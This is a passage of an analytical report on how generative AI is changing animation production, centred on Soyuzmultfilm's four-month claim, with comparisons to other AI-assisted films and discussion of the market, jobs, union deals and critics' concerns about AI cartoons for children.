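Karen Sakhinov's "Don Ku-Ku" is the most informative Russian case because he describes how the work went as well as how long it took. It is a comedy about a cucumber who wants to break into show business. Sakhinov made it with a team called Mirage Vision for a contest for AI-made content. The contest required 30 episodes of up to three minutes each, in a vertical format for phone screens.

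The whole cycle took six months, including promotion, Sakhinov said in Film Pro's *От промпта до премьеры*. He spent two of those months writing the script with two screenwriters and a creative producer. He called this a real challenge because it left almost no time to think things over or rewrite. The team used AI to prepare summaries and episode outlines, but people wrote the script itself.

Specialists then used AI tools for most other stages:

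- Nano Banana and GPT Image for concept art and storyboards
- Seedance for video
- ElevenLabs for voices, although actors played the main characters
- Claude and ChatGPT for rough 3D previews and some of the rough editing

A composer wrote the music. The models had trouble keeping the cucumber the same size, and Sakhinov had to keep adjusting the production process as new versions came out.

He said a professional will get a good result on the third attempt, but can also spend a whole shift on one difficult shot. Kleverov now makes five to ten attempts for each shot he keeps, depending on the quality of the starting image. For a Toys "R" Us advertisement in 2024, he needed about a thousand attempts for some shots. Because the process has improved so much in two years, old estimates of how fast AI can produce a film are unreliable. Sakhinov says a single good shot is now easy to get, but the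 director's main work is making the shots fit together and giving the team useful feedback quickly.

At full length, the 30 episodes would run for 90 minutes, or up to 15 finished minutes a month. That is nearly seven times the rate of about 2.2 minutes a month for the three-year feature in the earlier example. AI can't be credited with the whole difference, because a studio would not plan a phone comedy like a cinema feature. Film Pro's introduction mentions savings of "tens of millions of roubles". Without a budget for the series or a cost estimate for a conventional version, that figure can't be converted to a percentage.

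The streaming service KION has released the first season of "Poncho Moncho", a musical cartoon for children. Its 26 five-minute episodes total 130 minutes, longer than most animated features. Film Pro's *КИОН выпустил музыкальный мультсериал, созданный с помощью ИИ* says the makers used AI but gives no production time, cost or team size. The series shows that a Russian company can release a long AI-assisted cartoon, but it would be a better comparison if its makers published their schedule, because there is no evidence here that AI made the work faster.

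VSE42.RU reports Tsybryaeva's estimate that sculpting everything in her plasticine film by hand would have taken "years", but does not report how long the film took with AI filling in the crowd.

In ProfiCinema's *Вадим Сотсков* (2026), Vadim Sotskov, who runs the Russian animation studio KinoAtis, names creativity and speed as the two factors that will determine the future of the animation industry. His view helps explain why a studio would advertise a short schedule, but it isn't evidence of how many months AI can save.

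### The cases side by side

The table leaves out "The Furry Wild West", which is still only a plan, and "DreadClub", whose only figure is its budget. "None" means the published figures came without a baseline.

| Production | Length | Team and tools | Time | Cost | Baseline | Who gave the figures | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Critterz", 2025 plan | Feature | About 30 people; OpenAI models | 9 months | Under $30 million | 3 years; $100–200 million | Producers; AFP for the baseline | Missed its May 2026 premiere |
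| "Critterz", current plan | Feature | Woven and several video models | 16–19 months from announcement to release | No new figure | 3 years | Producers for the release date | Due in early 2027 |
| "El Eternauta" | One effects sequence | Netflix effects artists; AI tools | 10 times faster | No figure | Ordinary effects tools | Netflix's co-chief executive | Released in April 2025 |
| Netflix documentary | 17 minutes of footage | Generative AI | Twice as fast | Half | Ordinary production | Netflix's co-chief executive | Footage finished by July 2026 |
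| "Hell Grind" | 95 minutes | 15 people; Higgsfield | 14 days | Under $500,000 | At least $50 million; no time given | Komersant, probably from the makers | Finished |
| "Gods Don't Give Gifts" | Feature | About 31 people; AI for every image | 1 year | No figure | None | Director | In one Los Angeles cinema |
| "Apartment" | Film | Live actors; Veo 3 and Nano Banana | 4 days of filming | No figure | None | Google | Finished |
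| "Don Ku-Ku" | 30 episodes of up to 3 minutes | Mirage Vision; Seedance and others | 6 months with promotion | "Tens of millions of roubles" saved | None | Director; Film Pro for the saving | Finished |
| "Poncho Moncho" | 26 episodes of 5 minutes | AI tools | No figure | No figure | None | No production figures | Released on KION |
| Nizhny Novgorod plasticine film | Short film | Hand-made main characters; AI for over 200 others | No figure | No figure | "Years" if sculpted entirely by hand | Head of the studio | Finished |

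Almost every figure comes from a producer, a director or a company that sells the tools, all of whom have an interest in the result. The figures may still be accurate, since a director knows better than anyone how long a film took. The baselines deserve more suspicion because they are mostly estimates.

A tenfold gain is believable for a single shot, and some shots now seem to gain even more, since Kleverov needs fewer attempts than before. Short episodes also suit AI because a team can keep the style simple, reuse characters and settings, and hide weak shots with quick cuts. Yet the script for "Don Ku-Ku" still took two months. A script that took as long would have used half of Soyuzmultfilm's four months before the team generated any shots.

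Features vary much more. "Hell Grind" is the only one in the table that plausibly beats a ninefold cut, but it had a team of prompt engineers, and the writing may already have been done. London's team used AI for every image and still took three times as long as Soyuzmultfilm reported. "Critterz", whose artists drew the characters and settings by hand, has taken even longer. Soyuzmultfilm is a traditional studio with a famous style to protect, so its way of working is probably closer to that of "Critterz" than to that of "Hell Grind".

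The four-month figure is easier to believe if the Ivanova project is a short series in a simple style. Without the promotion, Sakhinov's schedule might not have been much longer than four months. But a modest series of short episodes would rarely take three years, so the three-year baseline would then be doubtful.

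## Why does Soyuzmultfilm want AI, and what limits has it set?

Soyuzmultfilm's managers say they use AI because some work takes too long and costs too much by hand. They also say AI should do only routine tasks and a person should direct it. The October claim that AI cut a three-year project to four months fits the limit to routine tasks only if most of the work on a cartoon counts as routine, or if the four months leave out the writing and design. The studio probably has commercial reasons too, since Russian cartoons are losing cinema audiences and a studio that builds franchises from books would gain a lot from trying out stories quickly.

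### "Hybrid" and "routine"

In September 2025, Slashcheva said the studio had clear performance targets for using AI, www1.ru reported. Its teams were testing AI for restoring old cartoons, automating character animation, generating backgrounds, stylising images, rendering and voice work. AI would take over routine tasks, while artists and directors would keep the creative work. Managers who have to meet such targets have a reason to publicise large savings.

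On 8 April 2026 Slashcheva went further and said that all of the studio's production "will become a hybrid of traditional technologies and AI". The next day the studio's position was that it would use AI only for routine tasks. Sukhorukov, writing in the magazine Profil, called this in effect a denial of her statement. His headline and summary give no reason for the change. The word "all" may have alarmed fans of the old films, or the press office may have thought journalists had made too much of it, but these are guesses.

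"Denial" may be too strong. Slashcheva was talking about how many productions would use AI, while the second statement was about which tasks it would do. If every film had AI-made crowds and hand-drawn heroes, all production would be hybrid, but AI would still do only routine work. The statements conflict only if "hybrid" meant that AI would share in the design, acting or direction, and the one phrase Sukhorukov quotes isn't enough to tell whether it did. The studio also kept talking about AI, and a week later the state news service Vesti ran a story whose headline gave the studio's view of AI's advantages in animation.

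The April limit is unclear because "routine" has no fixed meaning in animation. Colouring a thousand frames is routine by any standard, but drawing a forest behind the characters may be routine to a director who cares mainly about the acting and central to the film for one who cares about atmosphere.

In late August 2026, Osetinskaya, the general producer, gave a more concrete list of uses at a Moscow film-week session covered by Lenta.ru. She said the studio used AI for short videos with popular characters such as Cheburashka, because making them by hand is "long and expensive". She said it also used AI for crowds and to help its animators generate prototypes of characters, costumes, locations and props.

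The short videos are a sensible place to start. Sergei Ryabov, head of the company AI Lab, told the same session that trailers are easy for AI because they have no long dialogues or complex emotional scenes. Character prototypes are harder to call routine because, while some are rough sketches that an artist throws away, others can set the hero's look for years.

Osetinskaya said the studio is experimenting with using AI to convert its 104 episodes of "Umka", a 2D children's series, to 3D. If that goes well, she said, it might restore and modernize the classics in its "golden collection". These cartoons already have a story, timing and character designs, so AI could produce new versions without anyone repeating the slowest stages.

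### The anniversary contest

The studio set no such limit for the public. For its 90th anniversary it ran a contest called "Well, AI, Just You Wait!", a pun on its series about the wolf and the hare, with the bank Sber and the programming school School 21. Families had to make an animated greeting to the studio with AI, and could use it at any stage, including the script, according to the Russian Animated Film Association's *Well, AI, Just You Wait!*. The other rules were simple:

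- Children had to work with their parents.
- The video had to include the numbers 9 and 0.
- Entrants could use the studio's characters or invent their own.
- They had to use Russian AI models, such as GigaChat and Kandinsky.
- The deadline was 10 April 2026, two days after Slashcheva's "hybrid" remark.

The winner would receive a million roubles, the runner-up 250,000, and the third-place entrant a Sber smart television. The studio would add ten smaller prizes. Gavriil Gordeev, general producer of the streaming service Okko, chaired the jury. The announcement predates the judging and does not list any winners.

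The family contest shows that the studio is willing to attach its name and characters to AI-made cartoons. It is weak evidence of how the studio makes its own films, since parents and young children aren't expected to draw every frame. Sber also had an interest in the contest, which promoted its own AI models, GigaChat and Kandinsky. Culture minister Olga Lyubimova praised the contest for giving creators "access to the most advanced tools". Soyuzmultfilm relies on the state's goodwill, which gives it another reason to look modern, though nobody at the studio has said so.

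### Rykalova on testing stories

Evgenia Rykalova looks after Soyuzmultfilm's franchises and searches for new stories as its brand director, an appointment that became public in July 2026. She came from publishing, where she ran the book service Stroki and held senior posts at Eksmo and at Mann, Ivanov and Ferber. Victoria Belova interviewed her in September for the marketing site Sostav, in *«Это капитализация индустрии, а не кризис»* (2026).

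Rykalova said a book is the foundation of a "content universe", a set of films, games and products that share characters and a setting, and is "the cheapest way to test it". Her favourite example is *The Witcher*, which began as a book by Andrzej Sapkowski. A publisher can find out whether readers like a hero by paying only for writing and printing, while a studio that starts with a feature film has to pay for the film first.

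She makes an exception for some cartoons, such as educational series for children aged two to four, for which a novel would be a poor test. She said such a series is less a story than a tool for developing skills, and that the same method can also be used in printed materials, games and construction sets.

Belova writes in the introduction that the two also discussed testing possible hits in inexpensive formats, and which stories "fast content" will affect first. Rykalova holds that AI has already changed work with content but can't fully replace the person who decides whether to launch a project. This limit differs from the April one because it leaves only that decision to a person, and an AI system could do a great deal of creative work before and after it.

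### Mashkovtsev on human direction

Two weeks after the October announcement, Mashkovtsev, the general director, described an even broader role for AI, saying that film-makers could use it to make an original project but that it was useful only if a human directed it, RT reported. He pointed out that cinema and animation themselves grew out of new technology, and said AI can be seen as one more technology replacing earlier ones. In his view, audiences don't think about how a film was made and care more about its moral side. On 4 November he said AI should become an ordinary film production tool, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Директор «Союзмультфильма» Машковцев высказался о будущем ИИ в кино* (2026).

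The comparison with earlier technology is fair up to a point. Computers took over colouring and camera work that people once did by hand, and few viewers now mind. But unlike a paint program, a generative video model determines where a character looks and how long she pauses, unless someone gives it rough animation to follow. "A human directs it" can therefore mean anything from drawing the key poses to picking the best of ten clips.

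His argument about morality fits how the studio describes itself. Slashcheva told Kashevarova in June that Soyuzmultfilm stood for kindness, respect, love and preserving a "cultural code", and that its cartoons would never contain torn-off heads. Because the studio defines itself by these values rather than by hand drawing, it can change its tools more easily.

### Does the four-month claim fit the April limit?

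If the four months run from a blank page to a finished film, they are hard to reconcile with the studio's claim that it uses AI for routine work. By the speed-up formula, even if AI did its share of the work 20 times faster, people would have had only about ten weeks for everything else. Both statements could be true only if AI also sped up much of the writing, design and directing, and the studio counted that work as routine.

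The table compares the main kinds of work with the lists Slashcheva gave in 2025 and Osetinskaya gave in 2026. The last column is a judgement, and an animator might classify some of the work differently.

| Work | On the studio's lists? | Is it routine? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Script | No | No |
| Character and location design | Yes, as prototypes | Variations on an approved design are; inventing the hero isn't |
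| Storyboard and animatic | No | Mostly not, because the director works out the storytelling here |
| Backgrounds | Yes | Often, once an artist has set the style |
| Crowds | Yes | Yes |
| Main characters' movement | Yes | Colouring and in-between frames are; acting isn't |
| Rendering | Yes | Yes |
| Voices | Yes | Temporary dialogue is; a leading performance isn't |
| Editing and music | No | Syncing and clean-up are; cutting a scene and composing aren't |

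The script is the biggest obstacle, because it takes months and appears on neither list. Design is almost as big an obstacle, because artists may have to draw a lot before AI generates the pictures. The series "Kaifsk. City of Gnomes", made for Okko, has an AI-generated town, but its creative producer, Ilya Shutov, said at the session covered by Lenta.ru that dozens of artists had worked on the sketches.

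Judging AI's output is also skilled work. Two founders of the platform Forge Cinema AI said at the same session that a team may have to generate a thousand minutes of video to get one usable minute of an action scene. Watching all of it would take one person nearly 17 hours. That ratio is much worse than the five to ten attempts per shot that Kleverov reports for "Critterz", and a quiet children's cartoon should need even fewer. But someone with a good eye still has to choose which footage to use, so it seems wrong to call this work routine.

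The claim fits the April limit much better if the four months began after the script, designs and animatic were ready. The studio could then have stayed within the limit by using AI for colouring, backgrounds, in-between frames and rendering, and leaving the acting to animators.

Slashcheva said on 10 June that two features based on books by Russian writers, *Malusha and the Enchanted Prince* and *Secrets of Charovodye*, were already in the works. Stanislav Mamrov reported this for Vesti in *Парки, игровое кино и мерч* (2026) without naming the writers, so the Ivanova project could be either film or neither. If it is one of them, it had been under way for more than four months when Moscow 24 published its report on 14 October. If it was also still unfinished then, as the future tense in that report suggests, the four months can't cover the whole production.

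Mashkovtsev's limit is much easier to meet. A film in which AI drew every frame would meet it, as long as a director chose every shot. The studio may have relaxed its policy between April and October, or its general director and its press office may describe the same policy differently.

### The market for Russian cartoons

The figures suggest a link between Soyuzmultfilm's interest in AI and the state of the market, but this is an inference, since none of the managers' remarks above connects the two. Russian animated films took 3.94 billion roubles at the box office in 2024 and 3.21 billion in 2025, a fall of about 19%. Admissions fell by about 32%, from 13.75 million to 9.33 million. The trade outlet Cinemaplex compiled the figures, which appear in the Russian Animated Film Association's *Russian Animation Expands Production but Remains Dependent on State Support*.

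Revenue fell less than attendance because ticket prices rose. Dividing revenue by attendance gives an average price of about 287 roubles in 2024 and 344 in 2025, a rise of 20%. Irina Mastusova, the association's executive director, said a single visit can cost a family 2,000 to 3,000 roubles. In the first five months of 2026, revenue was 244.1 million roubles, about 8% less than a year earlier. This is a weak guide to the full year, because the first five months of 2025 brought in only about a twelfth of that year's total.

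Meanwhile, Russian studios released 14 animated features in 2025, up from three or four a year several years earlier. If all of that year's admissions went to those 14 films, each sold about 670,000 tickets on average. Cinemas keep roughly half the ticket price, so an average film would bring its makers and distributor about 115 million roubles, around a tenth of what Slashcheva planned to spend on each of her live-action science-fiction films. A cartoon may cost much less than those, but a studio in this market still badly needs lower costs, because a few hits usually take most of the money and many films must earn less than the average.

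AI can lower costs but can't bring the audience back. Mastusova also blames cinemas, which treat animation as something for small children and give it cheap morning screenings. She says this is why *Finnick 2*, a 2025 feature for somewhat older viewers, didn't reach them. A film made in four months would get the same morning slots. If every studio works faster, more films will compete for the same families.

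State money covers much of the gap. Mastusova credits subsidies from the Cinema Fund, the state body that finances films, with much of the growth in features. The Russian Animated Film Association's *Classical Literature in Animation* reports that Slashcheva thanked Vladimir Putin at the Presidential Council for Culture for his attention to the industry, and praised its tax incentives and the fund's separate competition for animation. Slashcheva chairs the association, which has an interest in continued support, so its account of the sector's dependence isn't neutral, but the fall in admissions is good evidence of that dependence.

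Whether the Ivanova project is a series or a feature affects how the state could pay for it. A law approved on 25 April allows the federal budget to cover up to 100% of the cost of children's animation, according to the Russian Animated Film Association's *Russia Introduces Full State Funding for Animation*. Mastusova says the law doesn't apply to features, which still go through the Cinema Fund. A series could therefore be fully funded, which would give the studio less need to save money. The studio could still want speed, because a team that finishes early can start on the next project. But if it advertises that a three-year job now takes four months, officials may ask why the next grant should be as large as the last.

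### What speed changes for a studio that builds franchises

The Russian Animated Film Association's *Russian Animation Association Reviews 2025 Results and Discusses Industry Development* gives two estimates of the size of the Russian animation market, 20.2 billion roubles and 12.3 billion, from two agencies that probably count different things. The 2025 box office is about 16% of the larger figure and 26% of the smaller, so on either estimate most of the money comes from outside cinemas.

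In June Slashcheva told Mamrov that Soyuzmultfilm planned new episodes of "Prostokvashino" and "Cheburashka", a series for the very young, live-action family films, toys, clothes, children's centres and parks. She also promised that the studio would keep making short films in the traditional way and stay open to new directors. In a business like this, a cartoon that earns little on its own can still pay for itself by making a character popular.

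Faster production would help most with finding new characters. If an adaptation takes three years, the studio has to commit to a book long before it knows whether children will like the film, and a reader who loved the book at seven is ten when the film comes out. If it takes four months, the studio could release the film while the book is still on display in shops. If nobody watched, it could drop the idea before paying for the toys.

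Suppose, as an invented example, that any adaptation has a 20% chance of starting a successful franchise, and that in three years a team can make either one project or nine four-month projects. The chance that at least one of the nine succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. Even if rushing halved each cartoon's chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

This is the best commercial argument for speed, and it fits Rykalova's interest in cheap tests, although she didn't present it as the reason for the Ivanova project. But the calculation overstates the fast studio's advantage. It holds only if the nine attempts are independent, and nine hurried cartoons from one team may well share the same faults. It also leaves out the cost of promoting nine releases instead of one. A run of weak cartoons could damage the reputation that gets new Soyuzmultfilm titles noticed.

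Faster production would make the choice of book, which Rykalova reserves for people, more important, because a team that used to need one good book every three years would need nine.

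## What does faster production mean for animators' jobs?

Animators can't judge the risk to their jobs from the four-month figure alone, because a cartoon finished sooner can still take just as much work. If AI reduces the work in each cartoon, employment depends on how many more cartoons studios make. So far nobody has shown that AI has caused large job losses in animation. Junior jobs seem more at risk, because AI is best at the tasks beginners learn from.

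### How much labour a four-month film takes

Suppose 60 people would need 36 months to make a film. That is 36 months of calendar time and 60 × 36 = 2,160 person-months of labour time. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the size of the team that makes the film in four months instead:

| People | Months | Person-months | Labour saved per film | Films needed to keep total labour the same |
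| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 36 | 2,160 | – | 1 |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 89% | 9 |
| 180 | 4 | 720 | 67% | 3 |
| 540 | 4 | 2,160 | None | 1 |

Soyuzmultfilm didn't give a team size in its announcement, so the effect on labour is unknown. If a film that took 60 people three years now takes the same 60 people four months, the studio will run out of work for them unless it makes nine times as many films, but if the faster schedule takes 540 people, AI has saved no labour.

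Even the team size would not show who does the work. A month of a prompt engineer's work counts the same as a month of an animator's, and most of the 15 people who made "Hell Grind" were prompt engineers. A studio could replace many of its animators without reducing its payroll.

Output seems unlikely to rise ninefold, because it is hard to see where enough viewers would come from. Russian studios make about 9,700 minutes of animation a year, according to figures from Moscow's Creative Industries Agency in the Russian Animated Film Association's *More Than Half of Russia's Animation Professionals Work in Moscow*. Nine times that would be 87,300 minutes, or almost four hours of new Russian cartoons every day. Russian cartoons were already losing cinema audiences in 2025.

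A threefold rise, to about 80 minutes a day, is easier to imagine. Studios could sell more abroad, and lower costs would make it worth animating things nobody would have paid for before. Soyuzmultfilm's short Cheburashka videos may be an example.

### What the job figures show

Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs there fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. These figures include live action. The count of production jobs also starts before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started the fall.

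People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* links AI to a more recent loss of 6,700 jobs in the county's film and sound recording industry in the year to May 2026. As evidence, it cites a report that AI tools can cut the cost of animation by up to 90%. That doesn't show that any studio has made such savings or dismissed anyone as a result.

Comparing occupations is a better test, because if AI were the main cause of job losses, the occupations most exposed to it should have done worst. Otis College (2026), an art and design school in Los Angeles, measured exposure in three ways and found each time that the most exposed quarter of occupations had grown faster than the rest. Writers and artists had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers, whose work is less obviously open to automation, had lost them.

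Gallup compared artistic occupations using U.S. federal employment and pay statistics from 2017 to 2024. Pay followed much the same path in occupations more exposed to AI as in the others. Some highly exposed occupations had modestly weaker job growth in 2023.

Both results are mildly reassuring about artists in general but are weak evidence about animators. Animators are a small part of a large and varied group, so a steep fall among assistant animators might barely change the average. Gallup's data also end in 2024, when AI video was much worse than it is now.

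Adobe's more recent *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) compared two sets of US job advertisements from six months apart and found that the later set had more advertisements for creative professionals and mentioned AI skills more explicitly. It also surveyed 1,433 working creatives and studied 3,300 people in eleven countries who were training for creative work. It concluded that AI is redistributing work more than replacing people. This deserves less weight than the government statistics because six months is a short time, advertisements don't show how many people were hired, and Adobe sells AI tools to the people it surveyed.

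The best figures for Russia come from Gulnara Agamova, who heads the Moscow agency. She said that animation companies in Moscow employ more than 3,000 people, 57% of the national workforce, which implies roughly 5,300 nationwide. She added that the market is not shrinking and that Moscow's industry needs over 1,000 more people, including animators and artists.

Her agency exists to promote the industry, and "needs" may not strictly mean open vacancies. Her figures also can't show a trend without a count from earlier years. Still, an industry that wanted to grow by a third probably hadn't been dismissing artists on a large scale.

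### The forecasts of 2024

People were much more pessimistic three years ago. The consulting firm CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives, managers and producers in the American entertainment industry for a study published in January 2024. The study forecast that AI would affect 204,000 entertainment jobs within three years, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. About 118,500 of these were in film, television and animation, or 21.4% of all jobs in those fields, according to Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact Demands Urgent Attention* (2024).

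Los Angeles County has lost over a quarter of its film and TV jobs, but that is weak evidence for the study's predictions because the losses began before the study and have other likely causes. CVL counted a job as disrupted if employers consolidated, replaced or eliminated enough of its tasks. A person could therefore keep a "disrupted" job, and employment statistics don't record such jobs separately. The study is a better record of what managers expected than of what happened. It also had sponsors with a reason to warn about job losses, including the Animation Guild, the union for Hollywood's animation workers.

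### The layoffs of 2026

Large American studios cut many jobs in 2026, in animation as elsewhere. Jamie Lang covered several of these rounds for the trade site Cartoon Brew:

- In July, Pixar was reportedly among the hardest-hit divisions in Disney's third major round of cuts under its new chief executive, as Lang (2026), in *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid ‘Long And Lean’ Production Shift*, wrote.
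- In October, Netflix cut 1,000 jobs, some of them in animation. Its chiefs told staff in the same letter that business was "strong and growing", according to Lang's *Netflix Layoffs Hit Animation As Streamer Cuts 1,000 Jobs*.
- In November, Disney reportedly asked managers to cut their annual costs by 20%, partly through redundancies, as Lang's *Disney’s Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming* explains.
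- In December came a report that Skydance could cut half of the jobs at Warner Bros. It has nearly $87 billion of debt after their merger and wants to save $6 billion a year, according to Lang's *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs*.

The November cuts at Disney have the most direct reported link to AI of any of these cuts. Reports named AI adoption as a motive, according to *What Disney layoffs tell us about the future of jobs* (Cameron, 2026). The scholars Cameron interviewed gave different explanations. Kate Fortmueller, a film historian at Georgia State University, saw the cuts as part of a wider contraction, with studios and streamers making fewer productions after the boom of 2013 to 2022. Miranda Banks of Loyola Marymount University thought the reasons were specific to Disney, which has sought billions in savings since 2023.

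Pixar's cuts came after *Toy Story 5* had taken $1 billion, so a flop wasn't the reason. Foley (2026), in *Toy Story 5 made $1 billion*, reported that future Pixar films will need lower budgets. AI and budget cuts are hard to separate here, because each can cause the other. Managers may shrink a team because they believe AI will make films cheaper, or turn to AI because they have to save 20% and the team has already gone.

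Animators also worry about outsourcing and freelance work. Dan Salgarolo, an animation writer for eight years, told LAist that full-time writing jobs had become rarer in that time and that the profession was turning into "unsustainable gig work". Cartoon Brew's *Animation Jobs in the Age of AI* lists anime, adult animation and markets such as China and India as sources of new opportunities during the downturn. VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026) includes the pandemic, the Hollywood strikes and the collapse of the effects company Technicolor among the industry's recent troubles.

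### Which work shrinks and which grows

AI is best at drawing in-between frames, cleaning up lines, painting backgrounds and filling in crowds. Junior artists have traditionally done much of this work. More of the remaining time goes to directing the model, choosing between its outputs and correcting mistakes. These tasks all take experience, since an artist who has never drawn a turn of the head can't easily spot a badly timed one.

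On the day Moscow 24 reported the four-month project, seven heads of animation and effects companies discussed AI and jobs at a conference in Turin. *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference* (Lang, 2026) reported that Laurens Ehrmann, founder of the effects studio The Yard, stressed the need to develop artists' judgment as the tools speed up their work. Shawn Walsh of Cinesite thought the industry would need effects artists "for the foreseeable future" to manage the transition, but he was talking about people who already have the skills.

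The Animation Guild's AI task force predicted in September 2024 that entry-level jobs were most at risk and that people from under-represented groups could lose out as a result, according to Kidscreen's *The Animation Guild sounds the alarm* (2024). The guild is a union, but its prediction follows from what the tools do.

Another invented example shows how the effect on beginners can differ from the effect on total jobs. A studio has 4 lead animators and 16 assistants. AI takes over three quarters of the assistants' work, so the studio needs only 4 assistants, plus 2 experienced people to correct the output. The team shrinks from 20 to 10. Then lower costs allow the studio to double its output, and it employs 20 people again: 8 leads, 8 assistants and 4 correctors.

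Total employment is the same as before, but the studio has half as many places for beginners. It also needs 12 experienced people instead of 4, and they must have learned the craft somewhere. For a few years it can hire people other studios have laid off. After that, if every studio has made the same change, experienced animators will be hard to find.

Soyuzmultfilm has promised to limit AI to routine tasks, but that offers beginners little comfort because they usually start with those tasks. An open letter from French animation professionals against the plan to launch "Critterz" at Cannes, published in European Animation Journal's *Animation creation threatened by OpenAI* (2025), also offers them little protection. The signatories wanted to preserve the talents of technicians as well as creators, but their stated rule was that human authors should lead every work "in key artistic roles",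 which a film with a human director, a human designer and no assistants would satisfy.

### Moonbug's rules for its artists

404 Media's *Cocomelon's Studio Tells Its Artists to Start Experimenting With AI* describes two unpublished documents from Moonbug Entertainment, which makes *Cocomelon* and other very popular shows for small children. The documents, a generative AI policy and a "Studio AI Bible", give a rare view of how a large studio plans to divide the work.

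Moonbug lets its artists use AI for ideas, scripts, storyboards, design and animation, with limits at each stage. Writers may use it to refine a draft that a person wrote, but not to invent plot twists or song lyrics. Designers may use it to make generic trees and furniture, new outfits for existing characters, or 3D views of a character that someone has already drawn in 2D. New characters and important props must normally come from a person. Artists must redraw any fully AI-generated design before it goes into production.

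The rules also create some new work. Artists must save every prompt, keep AI-made files in a separate folder and explain how a person transformed any of them that end up in a show. Moonbug's lawyers must approve each tool. A spokesperson told 404 Media that people check the finished work frame by frame, and that the company doesn't currently use generative AI in its episodes.

Moonbug's reason for much of this is copyright. It tells staff in its guidelines that it can own only what a human has created, so it wants substantial human work in its main characters and worlds. This protects animators more firmly than goodwill would, because the company would risk its most valuable property by dropping them. But the protection is strongest for the people who design the main characters. Moonbug allows AI to make trees, furniture and costume changes, which are useful practice for junior artists, as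 long as an artist reworks the result.

According to 404 Media, a Moonbug spokesperson said the company was exploring whether AI could reduce repetitive work and let its teams make more stories. The article reports no promise about staff numbers. Netflix goes a little further in its guidelines, urging film-makers to protect employment for human talent, according to Animation Magazine.

### What the unions have won

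Members of the Animation Guild ratified a contract with the Hollywood studios in December 2024. It runs until 2027 and includes pay rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5%. It also requires studios to notify and consult workers about AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024). Terms like these give workers warning and a chance to object, but no power to block the use of AI.

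Three of the Animation Guild's negotiators opposed the deal because of its AI terms. The Guild's executive board unanimously recommended it as the strongest contract in a decade, Animation Magazine (2024) reported. Members approved it with 76.1% of the vote, according to Cartoon Brew, although 67% of respondents to a Guild survey in March 2024 did not look favourably on the use of AI at work, as Animation Magazine reported. Steve Kaplan, the Guild's business representative, admitted after the vote that generative AI needed more attention. He said in TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers* that the union would lobby for laws and for tax incentives for human-made work.

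Voice actors got more specific protections in their 2023 agreements for television animation. A producer who uses a synthetic voice in place of an actor must notify the union and bargain over payment, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024). A producer who creates such a voice by putting an actor's name in a prompt needs the actor's consent. Similar terms for artists would be harder to write, because an actor has one recognisable voice, while an AI-generated background may draw on the work of thousands of painters.

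### More titles, or fewer people who learn the craft?

Alexander Afanasyev, a director and production supervisor at the Moscow studio Parovoz, expects AI to create more work for people, "and for artists in particular". In the Russian Animated Film Association's *There will only be more work for artists*, he compares the change to the Industrial Revolution and warns that the transition may be turbulent. He uses AI for research but sees no direct role for it in his next film.

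Economists use the same kind of history to argue that a cheaper product can sell so much more that the industry employs more people. Lower costs could let small animation studios make films they couldn't otherwise afford, and let large ones take risks on new characters. RT reported that Georgy Ostapkovich of Moscow's Higher School of Economics also expects AI to change people's duties in the next few years without replacing their labour.

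Afanasyev's career, though, supports the other side. He got into animation by asking for an internship at a studio where his university teacher worked. He then spent more than ten years in production and became a supervisor before directing his first film. He says every director must understand the realities of production. If AI does the simple jobs, a studio has less reason to take on a student. Sculpting the crowd for the Nizhny Novgorod plasticine film, for example, would have given a trainee a lot of practice.

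Film schools could replace some of that practice, but they can't easily reproduce several years of paid work under a demanding lead animator. Agamova said that Moscow's games and animation cluster is helping companies work with universities, and that studios want people who combine drawing or directing with skills such as 3D graphics and AI. Zaitcev (2025), an animation lecturer at VGIK, the state film school in Moscow, writes of "new horizons" for the art in *Neural networks in modern animation art*.

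Faster production could plausibly create more animation jobs overall if demand grows enough, but a ninefold rise in demand, matching the cut from three years to four months, is far too much to count on. Beginners are less likely to benefit, because even a studio that keeps its staff steady may hire fewer of them. This could take years to show up in job figures, since the experienced staff would still be there.

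Russia's industry has at least begun to discuss protecting creative work. On 31 August 2026, Mashkovtsev and the animation association's Mastusova joined a roundtable at the Civic Chamber, a state advisory body. The roundtable's topics included creators' control over their work, the use of that work to train AI and "measures to encourage creative labor", according to the Russian Animated Film Association's *Animation Industry Representatives Discuss Protecting Human Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026). Paid trainee posts could be one such measure. The state would be well placed to ask for them because it can now cover the full cost of a children's series.

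## What do critics say about AI-made cartoons for children?

Russian critics say that AI-made cartoons teach children bad speech, spoil their taste and make it harder for them to rest or concentrate. Most of this criticism applies to cheap clips that nobody has checked. A studio with a script, a director and actors can avoid many of these faults. But lifeless acting could be a problem in any AI-made film, and a four-month schedule leaves little time to repair a weak plot. The critics are giving their professional opinions and haven't measured how much harm these cartoons do, so the extent of it is uncertain. Under the AI law that the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, passed in July 2026, a studio doesn't have to tell parents that it used AI.

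### The objections in Izvestia

On 27 November 2026, six weeks after the Soyuzmultfilm announcement, the newspaper Izvestia published *Мыльная оперетта* ("Soap Operetta"; Borodina, 2026), an article on the dangers of AI series for children. Its summary line lists wrong word stress, mechanical music, a lack of emotion and primitive plots as causes of "degradation".

Inna Bogoroditskaya, a teacher of Russian language and literature, speech therapist and psychologist, has the same objections about speech and music. She told Izvestia that children may watch AI series only if the characters speak correctly and the voices and music are of high quality, according to REN TV's *Плюсы и минусы ИИ-сериалов для детей* (2026). Otherwise, she said, children learn wrong pronunciation, get a distorted idea of grammar and lose their sense of what is good, which pushes them "into the abyss of ignorance".

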